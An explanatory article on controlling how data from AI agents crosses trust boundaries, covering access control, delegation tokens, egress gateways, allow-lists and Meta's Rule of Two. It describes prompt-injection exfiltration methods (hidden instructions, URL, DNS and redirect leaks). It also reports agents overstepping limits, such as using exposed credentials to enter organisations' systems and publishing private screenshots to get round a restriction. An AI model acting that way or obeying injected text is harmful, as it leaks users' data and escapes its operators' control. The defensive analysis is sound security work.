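# Controlling how data and outputs produced by an AI agent cross trust boundaries

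## What crosses a trust boundary when an agent works

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools such as a search engine, a file store or an email account. People give agents work that a chatbot alone cannot finish, such as collecting records, drafting a document from them and sending it to somebody. Each step moves data, sometimes to another company or country. The controls on these movements come from computer security, network engineering and data-protection law, and most predate agents.

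*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A language model on its own only takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which the study calls the harness, carries out the actions.

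When an agent calls a tool, the model produces a short structured message, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the name of a file. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model usually keeps nothing between passes, so the harness sends it the user's instructions, the earlier steps and the tool results each time. If the model runs on another company's servers, a file that the agent reads is therefore sent to that company.

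A trust boundary is a place where data passes between parties or systems that different people control or that work under different rules. The term comes from threat modelling, in which engineers map a system's data flows to find where an attacker could do harm. According to the blog Shostack + Friends, Howard and LeBlanc's handbook *Writing Secure Code* did not use the term in its first edition in 2002 but defined it in the second, a year later. A trust boundary can also lie inside a company. For example, the payroll system and the shared file store may be in the same room and still follow different rules.

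Egress is the movement of data out across a trust boundary. An artefact is a discrete agent output that somebody can store and send, such as a report, message, image, dataset or program. The two do not always go together. For example, a web search that contains a client's name is egress, although most people would not think of it as a document the firm had sent out.

### From the client file to the lawyer

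Suppose a European consulting firm is in a dispute with a client over a bill. The firm's outside lawyer has asked for a report on what the disputed work cost, and an employee gives the job to an agent. The agent needs the client file, which contains contracts, letters and time sheets, and the salary table, which shows what each employee earns. It uses a hosted model, one that runs on the machines of another company, the provider. A second agent, run by the compliance department and without access to the salary table, checks the draft against the firm's rules for outside documents. The report will then go to the lawyer by email. She needs to know what the work cost, but not what any one employee earns.

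*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a similar assistant that crosses four boundaries: access to the records, disclosure to a hosted service, delegation of the review, and release outside the organisation. Logs and memory add a fifth boundary.

First, the agent reads the records, which copies them from the file store and the payroll system into the text that the harness keeps for the model. Nothing has left the firm yet, but two sets of data that the firm kept apart are now in one place. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists this as a separate risk, because an agent with access to several systems can combine their data in ways that nobody foresaw when granting access to each one.

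The harness then sends the model the employee's instructions together with whatever the agent has read so far, which may include the whole salary table when the report needs six lines of it. This crossing repeats with every pass through the loop, and a user who sees only a notice that the agent is reading a file can easily miss it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that leaked live passwords by reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a disclosure may depend more on the chosen method than on the task, since an agent that processed the same records on a local machine might produce an equally good report and send the provider nothing.

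The third crossing is the handover to the reviewing agent. The message is meant to contain only the draft, but it may also include extracts from the sources and the history of the task. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare workflow that returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record. To measure how common this is, the study ran five models through 1,000 scenarios with private records. The typical record held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Messages between agents contained at least one field that the task did not need in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the final output. In 41.7% of runs, an internal channel contained unneeded fields but the final output did not.

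Those percentages count any superfluous field, even one passed between two agents of the same organisation, so they measure exposure and are weak evidence of harm. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. A smaller test in the same paper, without attacks, found a rate of only 28 to 35% for messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but that test's runs without attacks still gave 69.3%, so the explanation cannot be right. The finding that messages between agents leak more than the final output is more reliable than the rates themselves, because it held for all five models.

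Delivery is the most obvious crossing. When a report leaves the firm, the recipient also gets the text of the email, the file name and anything left inside the file, such as tracked changes or a hidden sheet. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of agent safety, lists failures at this point that include outputs reaching the wrong recipient or workspace. They also include unsafe content in a bundle or handoff packet, outside the visible main document, where the people and programs downstream tend to trust it.

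A report can also reveal information from a source it doesn't include. If it states that a named analyst spent 100 hours on the project at a salary cost of €5,800, readers can work out a rate of €58 an hour and estimate the analyst's annual salary without seeing the salary table. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes the same point about summaries, recommendations and negotiation messages, which can all reveal a confidential fact without quoting it.

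An agent's logs and memory also collect data as it works. Logs record prompts, tool calls and results so that engineers can find faults, and memory stores information for later tasks. Salary figures used in a report can remain in both after the report is sent, where system administrators, an outside monitoring service or the agent on its next job for someone else can reach them. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that shared memory held data the task did not need in 46.7% of test runs. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, they found that logs leaked more often than requests to outside tools, which carried sensitive data in 62 to 86% of scenarios.

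### Three causes of wrongful transfer

The simplest cause is an honest mistake or oversharing, where nobody attacks but the agent sends too much or puts something in the wrong place while doing its job. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a case that the security firm Glow uncovered. Programmers like to attach screenshots to a proposed code change to show reviewers its effect. On GitHub, the website where many firms keep their code, a person can do this with a few clicks, but the command-line interface that agents use did not offer it for private projects. Agents instead put the screenshots in public projects and linked to them. The reviewers were allowed to see the screenshots, but this also made them visible to anyone on the internet.

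*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured oversharing in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, the agent's sources, which included emails, chats and meeting transcripts, contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not have. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The range was 8.3% to 45.8% when the recipient was outside the company, so the models generally leaked less often to outsiders, though still too often to be safe. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall rate, but it also passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed, so its low rate partly reflects sharing less information overall. The data were synthetic, a language model did the scoring, and the newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

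The second cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection, and he advises them to limit what a system could do after a successful injection.

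The consulting firm is vulnerable because its opponent in the dispute wrote some of the letters in the client file. One of them could contain an instruction in white type for any AI system to email the salary table to a certain address. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The firm's agent meets all three conditions because it has the salary table, the letters and an email account.

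The third cause is an agent that goes beyond its instructions without an attacker prompting it. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes an advisory that CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued on 15 October 2026. Several AI developers had told the agency that, during research and evaluation work on the internet, their systems had accessed live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The agents had used credentials and connection settings exposed in places such as public code repositories. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, and the developers found them in their own reviews. In the consulting firm, this would be an agent that finds a payroll administrator's password in an old email and uses it to look up bonuses the employee never asked for.

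There is no sharp line between this and an honest mistake, since the agents that published the screenshots were also working around a restriction to finish the job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats such shortcuts as a general hazard. One of its examples is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude a report built on salaries and a client's confidential file.

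### A separate decision at each boundary

The employee who gave the agent its task may read the salary table, and the agent, acting for that employee, may perhaps read it too. That does not determine whether the provider, the compliance department's agent or the lawyer may read it. Zhou and Zhang write, "A valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next." The firm cannot solve the problem by keeping the salaries from the agent, because the agent needs them to report the cost. *Agent-Native Applications* describes this as an asymmetry between access and disclosure, in which the agent may need internal data to do its work but must not pass them on.

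So the firm must settle different questions at different points, and each of the main controls deals with one of them. In the first question, a principal is any person, organisation, service or agent that can hold permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) similarly ties each boundary inside an agent's own software to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a given text is safe to place among trusted instructions.

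| Question | Control | In the consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| May this principal read it? | Access control | May the agent open the salary table? |
| May this machine connect there? | Network egress control | May the agent's server reach the address in the client's letter? |
| Does this content look sensitive? | Data-loss prevention | Does the email contain salary figures? |
| What sources went into this? | Information-flow control | Does the €5,800 derive from the salary table? |
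| Who approved this release? | Signed release | Did a partner approve this version for this lawyer? |
| Where does the processing happen? | Data residency | In which country do the provider's servers handle the prompts? |

The six questions can have different answers for the same transfer. An email to the lawyer may go to a permitted address and contain nothing that resembles a salary table, even though the €5,800 in its attachment derives from one. All six concern only the time up to delivery. If the firm later withdraws the lawyer's access to its systems, she still has the report, and the firm has to rely on conditions about what she may do with it, known as usage control.

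## Access control: permission to read and permission to send

Access control rules determine which principals may read or use which resources. In the consulting firm, the file store checks an employee's account against such rules before it opens the salary table. The firm could let the agent work under the employee's login, but the agent could then do everything the employee can, including things unrelated to the report. Or it could create a standing account for the agent, as firms do for programs such as a nightly payroll job. Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model*, an article on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, that standing accounts suit agents badly because they often have broad permissions and long-lived keys, while an agent's task may take a few minutes. Newer designs instead give the agent a limited credential for each task.

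### From sign-in to tool call

After the employee signs in and starts the task, an issuing service creates a token, a piece of data that the agent's software sends with each request to prove what the agent may do. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, describes how to swap a broad credential for a token limited to particular systems and operations. The token can also record that the agent is acting for this employee, so the payroll system can log both the agent and the employee.

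In Silverlock's model, the limits come from a template that someone at the firm writes once for each kind of task. When a task starts, the software takes the permissions in the template and removes any that the employee or the agent service lacks or that the resource's owner forbids. Silverlock calls the remaining permissions the task's capability ceiling. For the cost report, the ceiling might allow the agent to read one client's file and six rows of the salary table for ten minutes. The agent can't raise the ceiling while it works, so a job that needs more permissions has to restart as a new task.

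Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. A later standard, DPoP, ties the token to a cryptographic key and requires each request to include proof that the sender holds that key. The harness holds the key, and the model never receives it. However, the proof covers only the request's HTTP method and URL, so it would remain valid if somebody changed the recipient inside an email request. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the whole request, including the recipient, before the permission check, and then to execute exactly the request that passed.

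Some systems still need passwords or keys that last for months. A credential broker keeps these from the agent. In the broker that *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes, the agent refers to each secret by a placeholder, and the broker fills in the real value only after the call passes the permission check. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine therefore finds no long-lived keys there. SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, goes further by having the credential holder carry out the operation itself, and only if the operation matches the description the user approved.

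A policy engine is a program that checks permissions by comparing each proposed tool call with written rules. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider the most important design choice for agents to be having the engine refuse every call that no rule permits, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can do this at scale.

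Kodathala's engine first checks whether the user's role is allowed to use the tool. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses, email recipients and file size. Finally, it checks how often the agent has called the tool. Without the argument check, a user who is allowed to fetch web pages could fetch one from an attacker's server and send data out in the request.

### Filtering records before the model reads them

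Suppose a colleague without access to the salary table asks the agent what an analyst earns. The firm could give the model the whole table and instruct it not to tell them any salaries, or it could run the database query with the colleague's permissions, which would return no salaries. The guidance that Help Net Security describes recommends restricting the query, because prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to either.

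An instruction protects the salaries only if the model follows it every time, even when the colleague rephrases the question or a document contains a hidden order to ignore it. Relying on an instruction also means that the harness sends the salary table to the model's provider, whatever the model answers. Filtering keeps the salaries from the model, so it cannot disclose them even if it obeys an attacker completely. Filtering is also easier to test, because the firm can check a query against a list of permissions but cannot try every way of asking a question.

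Filtering becomes difficult when several people share an agent. Silverlock gives the example of Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion that draws on a source only Alice can read, and then Bob asks about the discussion. An answer based on that source leaks Alice's data to Bob, but if the agent uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. The data also leaks if the agent stores an answer it produced for Alice and later reuses it for Bob. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem. Until one exists, a firm can keep a separate workspace for each person or limit a shared agent to what everyone in the group may read.

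In the billing dispute, filtering by the employee's permissions would not withhold the salaries, because the employee is allowed to see them. The task's ceiling can only reduce the table to the six rows that the report needs.

### Handing work to a second agent

The drafting agent also has to give the compliance department's agent access to the draft. An agent should be able to pass on only permissions it already has. Otherwise, an agent controlled by a hidden instruction could start a helper with wider access and use it to reach records that it could not open itself. The rule also lets the firm use the first credential alone to work out the most that a whole chain of agents could do.

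Some tokens use cryptography so that any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may still choose which permissions go into the token. The cryptography then prevents anyone from widening those permissions later, but it does not correct an initial choice that was too broad.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) sets strict limits on delegation between agents. The first agent can pass on only some of its permissions. The second agent inherits every prohibition, and its time limit must fall within the first agent's. An agent with a single permission therefore cannot delegate it, which seems unnecessarily severe for an agent whose only job is to pass a draft on. Nelson recommends at most three hand-offs between agents before a user must authorise the work again, although the protocol's rule for creating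 credentials, read literally, allows only two.

Even when each agent stays within its own limit, several agents together can exceed the total allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one, so together they buy two. Similarly, two agents that may each send the lawyer one report could send her two different versions. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the allowance before it acts. Checking and reserving must happen in a single step so that two agents cannot both claim the same allowance.

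### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An attacker who controls an agent may be able to rewrite its access rules if the rules are stored on the same machine. Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps them on a separate gateway, for which the agent has no credentials. It is a prototype with published code, described in a single-author preprint.

Each message from a user carries an authentication code, which the user's software computes from the message, the time, a number used only once and a secret key. The gateway accepts a tool call only if it refers to the latest message with a valid code, and it applies the permissions of the person who sent that message. Text in a document therefore does not change whose permissions apply, even if it is presented as coming from the system's owner.

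Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. Among the 14 models that completed the test, the share of scenarios in which a model refused every time ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala notes that the set-up almost guaranteed this result, because the test gave the requester a role that did not allow those tools. The test does show that the result was the same for weak and strong models. Each decision took the gateway at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to a separate machine.

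A second test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. In these tasks the hidden instruction takes effect while the agent is working for a legitimate user, so checking the user's identity doesn't help. Across two models, with 20 pairs of task and attack for each, the gateway's list of approved payees blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded without the gateway either, so in this test it made the agents less useful without lowering the attack success rate. In the consulting firm, a list of approved recipients would also stop the first email to a newly hired lawyer.

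The gateway also controls only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala left the built-in file, shell and web tools of two agent systems switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. Whoever installs the gateway has to make sure that every call passes through its check, which security engineers call complete mediation.

Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol deals with a different risk, that the company operating the agent gives it instructions the user never agreed to. Before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt containing the permitted actions, the prohibitions, the time limit and a hash of the operator's instructions, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the instructions do. The receipt goes into a log that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks of the current situation against the receipt, and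 it refuses the action if the operator's instructions no longer match the hash.

The protocol is a proposal in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Nelson's draft has informational status and expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson's company, Authproof, has an early prototype that passes 1,305 automated tests of its features, but the draft includes no results against attackers and no timing measurements. The prototype also simulates the hardware evidence that is supposed to show which model is running.

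In the draft, the agent's own software carries out the checks, and Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent could obtain approval and then ignore the limits. The proposed answer is to add protected hardware and enforcement inside the operating system. The check against prompt injection rejects instructions from untrusted sources, but as written it runs only if the request has a source label, so an unlabeled request gets through.

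Silverlock's Agent Access Model is a reference architecture that others could build from, and the article reports no measurements. Its most distinctive part, the Trust Ratchet, takes permissions away as the agent reads sensitive data. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night. It starts with permission to open support cases with the processor. When the agent fetches the protected report, the harness holds the report back and withdraws that permission. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If a ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, the agent can no longer carry it out, and the permission does not return during the task.

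### Where permission to read ends

A Trust Ratchet in the consulting firm would remove the agent's access to outside email once it had read the salary table. That would defeat the instruction hidden in the client's letter, but it would also stop the agent from sending the report to the lawyer. Under Silverlock's rules, a new task would have to send it, and that task would treat the report as at least as sensitive as its sources unless an authorized person had lowered its classification. The firm still has to decide whether the lawyer may have the report. Lawful access to the client file and the salary table does not determine this, because the report is a new file and the rules on its sources do not cover who may receive it.

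A separate permission to send email may not settle the matter either. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that only grants permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver any other document to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement that this breaks as a formula:

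α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives everything those controls allow, α translates this into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The formula requires that the controls allow nothing outside the policy. Delivery to Bob is on the left side but not the right, so the implementation fails even though every component worked correctly.

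Putting the lawyer's address in the credential would fix that fault, but the policy engine would still allow the agent to read a file it may read, read a table it may read, and send an email to an approved address. A series of permitted calls can have a result that nobody would have permitted, which Kodathala lists as a limitation of aiAuthZ and similar systems. To prevent this, the engine would have to track that the €5,800 in the report came from the salary table, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

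A firm can reduce the problem by restricting the format of the output. Silverlock's finance agent cannot write free text to the company's messaging channel and can only post a fixed form with a status and some totals. The consulting firm could similarly limit its report to one total for the whole project. A form with a line for each analyst would still reveal their pay, though, and Silverlock acknowledges that a form that is too broad can leak information.

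Zhou and Zhang argue that when the drafting agent asks the compliance department's agent whether the report may go out, a yes authorizes the release only if the firm has given the compliance agent the power to approve releases. They make the same distinction for recipients. A trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but a request in a document to send a copy to somebody else cannot add that person.

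### Permissions and copies that outlast the task

A credential that stays valid after the report is finished is useful only to someone who should not have it. It may still be in a log or in the machine's memory, so Silverlock recommends that it expire no later than the task. Cancelling a credential early may be too slow to prevent a leak, because an agent can read a table and email it in much less than a minute. Nelson recommends that software check for cancelled receipts every 60 seconds, or every 300 seconds for batch work, and by default allows it to rely on information up to an hour old. Cancelling the first agent's receipt also leaves the second agent's valid unless the user cancels both.

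If the firm changes lawyers while the report is waiting in a queue, the message may still go to the old lawyers. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing the agent's credential does not cancel a request the mail service has already accepted. If the connection fails before the service confirms delivery, the firm doesn't know whether the report was sent and should check with the service before trying again. Ordinary software can attach the same identifier to both attempts so that the service can detect a duplicate, but an agent may rewrite the email or choose another tool, which makes the second attempt look like a new message.

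Withdrawing access to the salary table blocks future reading, but the figures may remain in the draft, the logs and the agent's memory, where the payroll system's rules don't apply. If the employee moves to another department and loses access to payroll, the agent could still use salaries from its memory in the employee's next cost estimate. To prevent that, the firm has to check the employee's current permissions whenever the agent uses its memory, as well as when it opens the table.

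## Network egress control: limiting where an agent can connect

A policy engine checks tool calls, but an agent that can run programs can send data without a tool call by writing code that opens a connection. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a command line with unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls. The guide treats a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records as incomplete unless the agent's environment also limits where the data can go. Network egress control sets that limit by blocking connections according to their destination, whichever program opens them.

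### The sandbox and the gateway

The agent runs its programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections they can use. The sandbox may be a set of operating system restrictions or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Programs inside it cannot connect to the internet directly. They can reach only an egress gateway outside the sandbox, which forwards requests to destinations on a list of approved destinations, the allow-list, and refuses all others.

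Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When a command asks for a domain that is not on the list, the gateway asks the user. The operating system enforces the restrictions, so they also cover any program the command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that this matters because software that checks tool calls can no longer monitor a command once it has launched another program, and attackers often use an approved tool to launch a forbidden one.

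NVIDIA's security testers list egress control first among three controls they consider mandatory. The other two stop the agent from writing files outside its working folder and from changing configuration files anywhere. Both protect the network restrictions, because some configuration files start programs that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic likewise says that without file isolation, an agent under an attacker's control could escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

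The network itself has to refuse direct connections so that an agent cannot bypass the gateway. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, notes that the model can see and remove the settings that direct traffic to a gateway. In the tests for *Permission Denied* (2026), which studied coding agents under tight restrictions, a firewall rejected any traffic from the agent's account that avoided the gateway, and the gateway refused every domain outside a list of 205 that programmers commonly need. Before the agent started, automatic probes confirmed that the blocks worked, tried several ways around them, and checked that permitted operations still succeeded.

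Specialists recommend that policy engines refuse everything no rule permits, and the same principle applies to network connections. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes, a server-management system. The design starts by blocking all traffic, then allows name lookups and connections to an internal tool gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The rules need to identify hosts by name because outside services often change their IP addresses. The separate sandboxes where the agent runs code normally get no outside access.

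A gateway can also check more than a request's domain. The one in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, decrypts the connection and checks the path within the site and the type of request, so a rule can permit reading one folder and nothing else. It can also log the requests it would have blocked while letting them through, which helps an administrator write the list of allowed destinations before enforcing it. The consulting firm's list would contain only the file store, the payroll system, the model provider and the mail service. If a letter from the client told the agent to upload the salary table to a website not on the list, the gateway would refuse the connection.

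Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested how much this adds to instructions in the prompt. Their agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send private data to an attacker's server. It did so in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those the summary that the user saw looked normal. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server. They then compared defences, with 30 runs for each:

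| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction never to follow web content | 67% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 57% |
| Domain allow-list | 0% |

With the allow-list, the model still tried to send the data in every run, and every attempt failed. The experiment used one small model, with seven billion parameters, and put the private data directly into its input, so larger models may fall for the attack less often. Lan and colleagues also chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list, so the 0% success rate applies to attacks that don't use an approved domain. There is little other research to compare this result with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, placed only one paper in its network egress control category.

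Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. This is a harder case for the model because its defences look for instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, and this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, by blocking the connection or by keeping the credentials out of reach.

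### Why approved domains still leak

An attacker can sometimes exploit a domain that the allowlist has to include. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose gateway must let traffic through to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to Anthropic under the attacker's account. The gateway forwarded them because the destination was approved. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now prefers to call it a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function reachable through it. The repaired gateway accepts only requests carrying the current session's credential.

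Any service that hosts many customers under one domain, such as a file-sharing site or code repository, creates the same problem. The agents that published internal screenshots put them on GitHub, so an allow-list that included GitHub would not have stopped them. Restricting paths as well as domains helps, but somebody must know what each path offers. *Avalon-M1* gives the example of a public server for code packages, which an agent needs for ordinary work but which also supplied later versions of the projects in which the agent was supposed to find and fix faults.

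Redirects are another weakness. A website can redirect a request to a different address, and many reputable sites forward visitors to wherever a link specifies. If the software checks only the first address and then follows the redirect, the request can end at a site that nobody approved. A gateway avoids this if it treats each redirect as a new request, but a web-reading tool on somebody else's server may follow redirects there, where the gateway can't check them. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can break into a legitimate site on the list or take over one of its abandoned subdomains.

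Name lookups can carry data out before any connection exists. To reach a site, a computer first queries a name server for the site's numerical address. If the server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data in the name the agent looks up, even if the gateway later refuses the connection. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted name servers. Those servers would also have to refuse names outside the list, or they would forward these queries too. Lan and colleagues did not test this route.

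In the consulting firm, the most serious gap is the mail service, which has to be on the list because the agent needs it to send the report. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to email the salary table to the opponent, the gateway detects only a connection to the firm's own mail server, just as it does when the report goes to the lawyer. The mail tool or the policy engine therefore has to check the recipient.

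### Private data in a web address

A program that requests a web page sends the site the full address, including everything after the domain name, and most sites record it. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make an agent request a page on the attacker's site with a client's name or a salary at the end of the address, and then read that data in the site's records. A rule that permits reading and forbids uploads doesn't stop this, because the agent appears only to be reading. The user may see nothing, because the software can send the request while loading an image or preparing a link preview.

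OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a defence in ChatGPT that lets the agent load an address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public pages. A crawler, a program that finds pages by following public links, builds the index without access to any user's conversations or accounts. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to look for another source, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of reputable sites, partly because those sites can redirect elsewhere and partly because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

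The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently of the user's conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. An address the agent had just composed, with a salary at the end, would not be in the index. A private link from the lawyer to a shared folder would also be missing, so the firm's employee would get a warning about a legitimate address.

OpenAI's stated guarantee is only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. It does not ensure that the page is truthful or free of hidden instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, considers the check a significant improvement but notes that some leakage remains possible. An agent allowed to load thousands of public addresses can still convey a little information through which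 ones it loads, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. The post suggests preventing the agent from loading the same address twice in a session, which would slow such a leak.

The check also works only where developers have installed it. The blogger reported the original flaw to OpenAI in early 2023 and later found that the company's first fix, from December of that year, was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Messaging apps create a similar gap because some of them automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message, according to the security company PromptArmor. If an agent's message contains a link with private data in it, the app may send the data without anyone clicking. That request comes from the messaging service, so it bypasses the agent's gateway.

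### Deciding when to cut the connection

For some tasks, the firm may prefer to block an agent's outside communication altogether. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule for when to do so, based on the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that anyone who lets an agent have all three should expect an attacker to be able to steal the data. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

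Newer models are much harder to fool than the one Lan and colleagues tested, but the argument still applies because an attacker can try many times, as an opponent in a dispute could by sending many letters. According to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a public benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted.

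Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta, because it also includes actions inside the organisation, such as deleting records.

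For the firm's agent, which has all three, removing each one would involve the following:

| Property removed | Change to the task | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads only the firm's own time sheets and salary data | The report cannot respond to the client's letters |
| B: private data | The agent works without salaries, and an employee adds the costs | An employee does the calculation |
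| C: external communication | The agent saves a draft, and an employee emails it | An employee reads and sends one email |

Removing C is the least disruptive option here, and Willison thinks this is generally true. The employee still has to read the draft carefully, because a hidden instruction could have put salary details in it. Meta also allows the agent to send emails itself, but only to trusted recipients.

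An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first searches the internet without access to private data. It then gains access to internal systems and loses its outside connection, and it cannot switch back. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet similarly withdraws the permission to send once the agent has read protected data.

Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things the rule does not address. An agent that reads only trusted files and may send email satisfies the rule but can still send the lawyer too much, as the agents in Fu and colleagues' office tests did. Counting properties separately for each session also assumes that a new session starts free of untrusted content. Anthropic warns that an instruction that gets into an agent's stored memory returns every time the agent starts. A session that cannot send anything could therefore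 pick up the instruction, and a later session with an email account could carry it out.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode blocks most of ChatGPT's connections to outside systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the versions that larger organisations, schools and healthcare providers use. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to the business accounts that small companies set up themselves. OpenAI says it is meant for people with unusually high security needs, such as executives, and that most users don't need it.

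The setting limits web browsing to pages that OpenAI has already stored, so page requests never leave the company's network. It also turns off file downloads from the web, deep research (OpenAI's name for long research tasks), and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites itself. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its document editor, cannot connect to the network, and ordinary answers cannot display images. Fixed software rules enforce these limits, so a hidden instruction cannot remove them even if it persuades the model.

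OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* also lists what the setting leaves open. Users can still upload files and share conversations, ChatGPT keeps its memory, and the setting does not affect whether OpenAI may use conversations for training. Nor does it limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In organisations that manage their own workspace, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them against enabling actions that write to an app unless they can be sure who will see the result. For example, if ChatGPT can write to a folder that a firm shares with its client, a hidden instruction could make it leak data through that folder.

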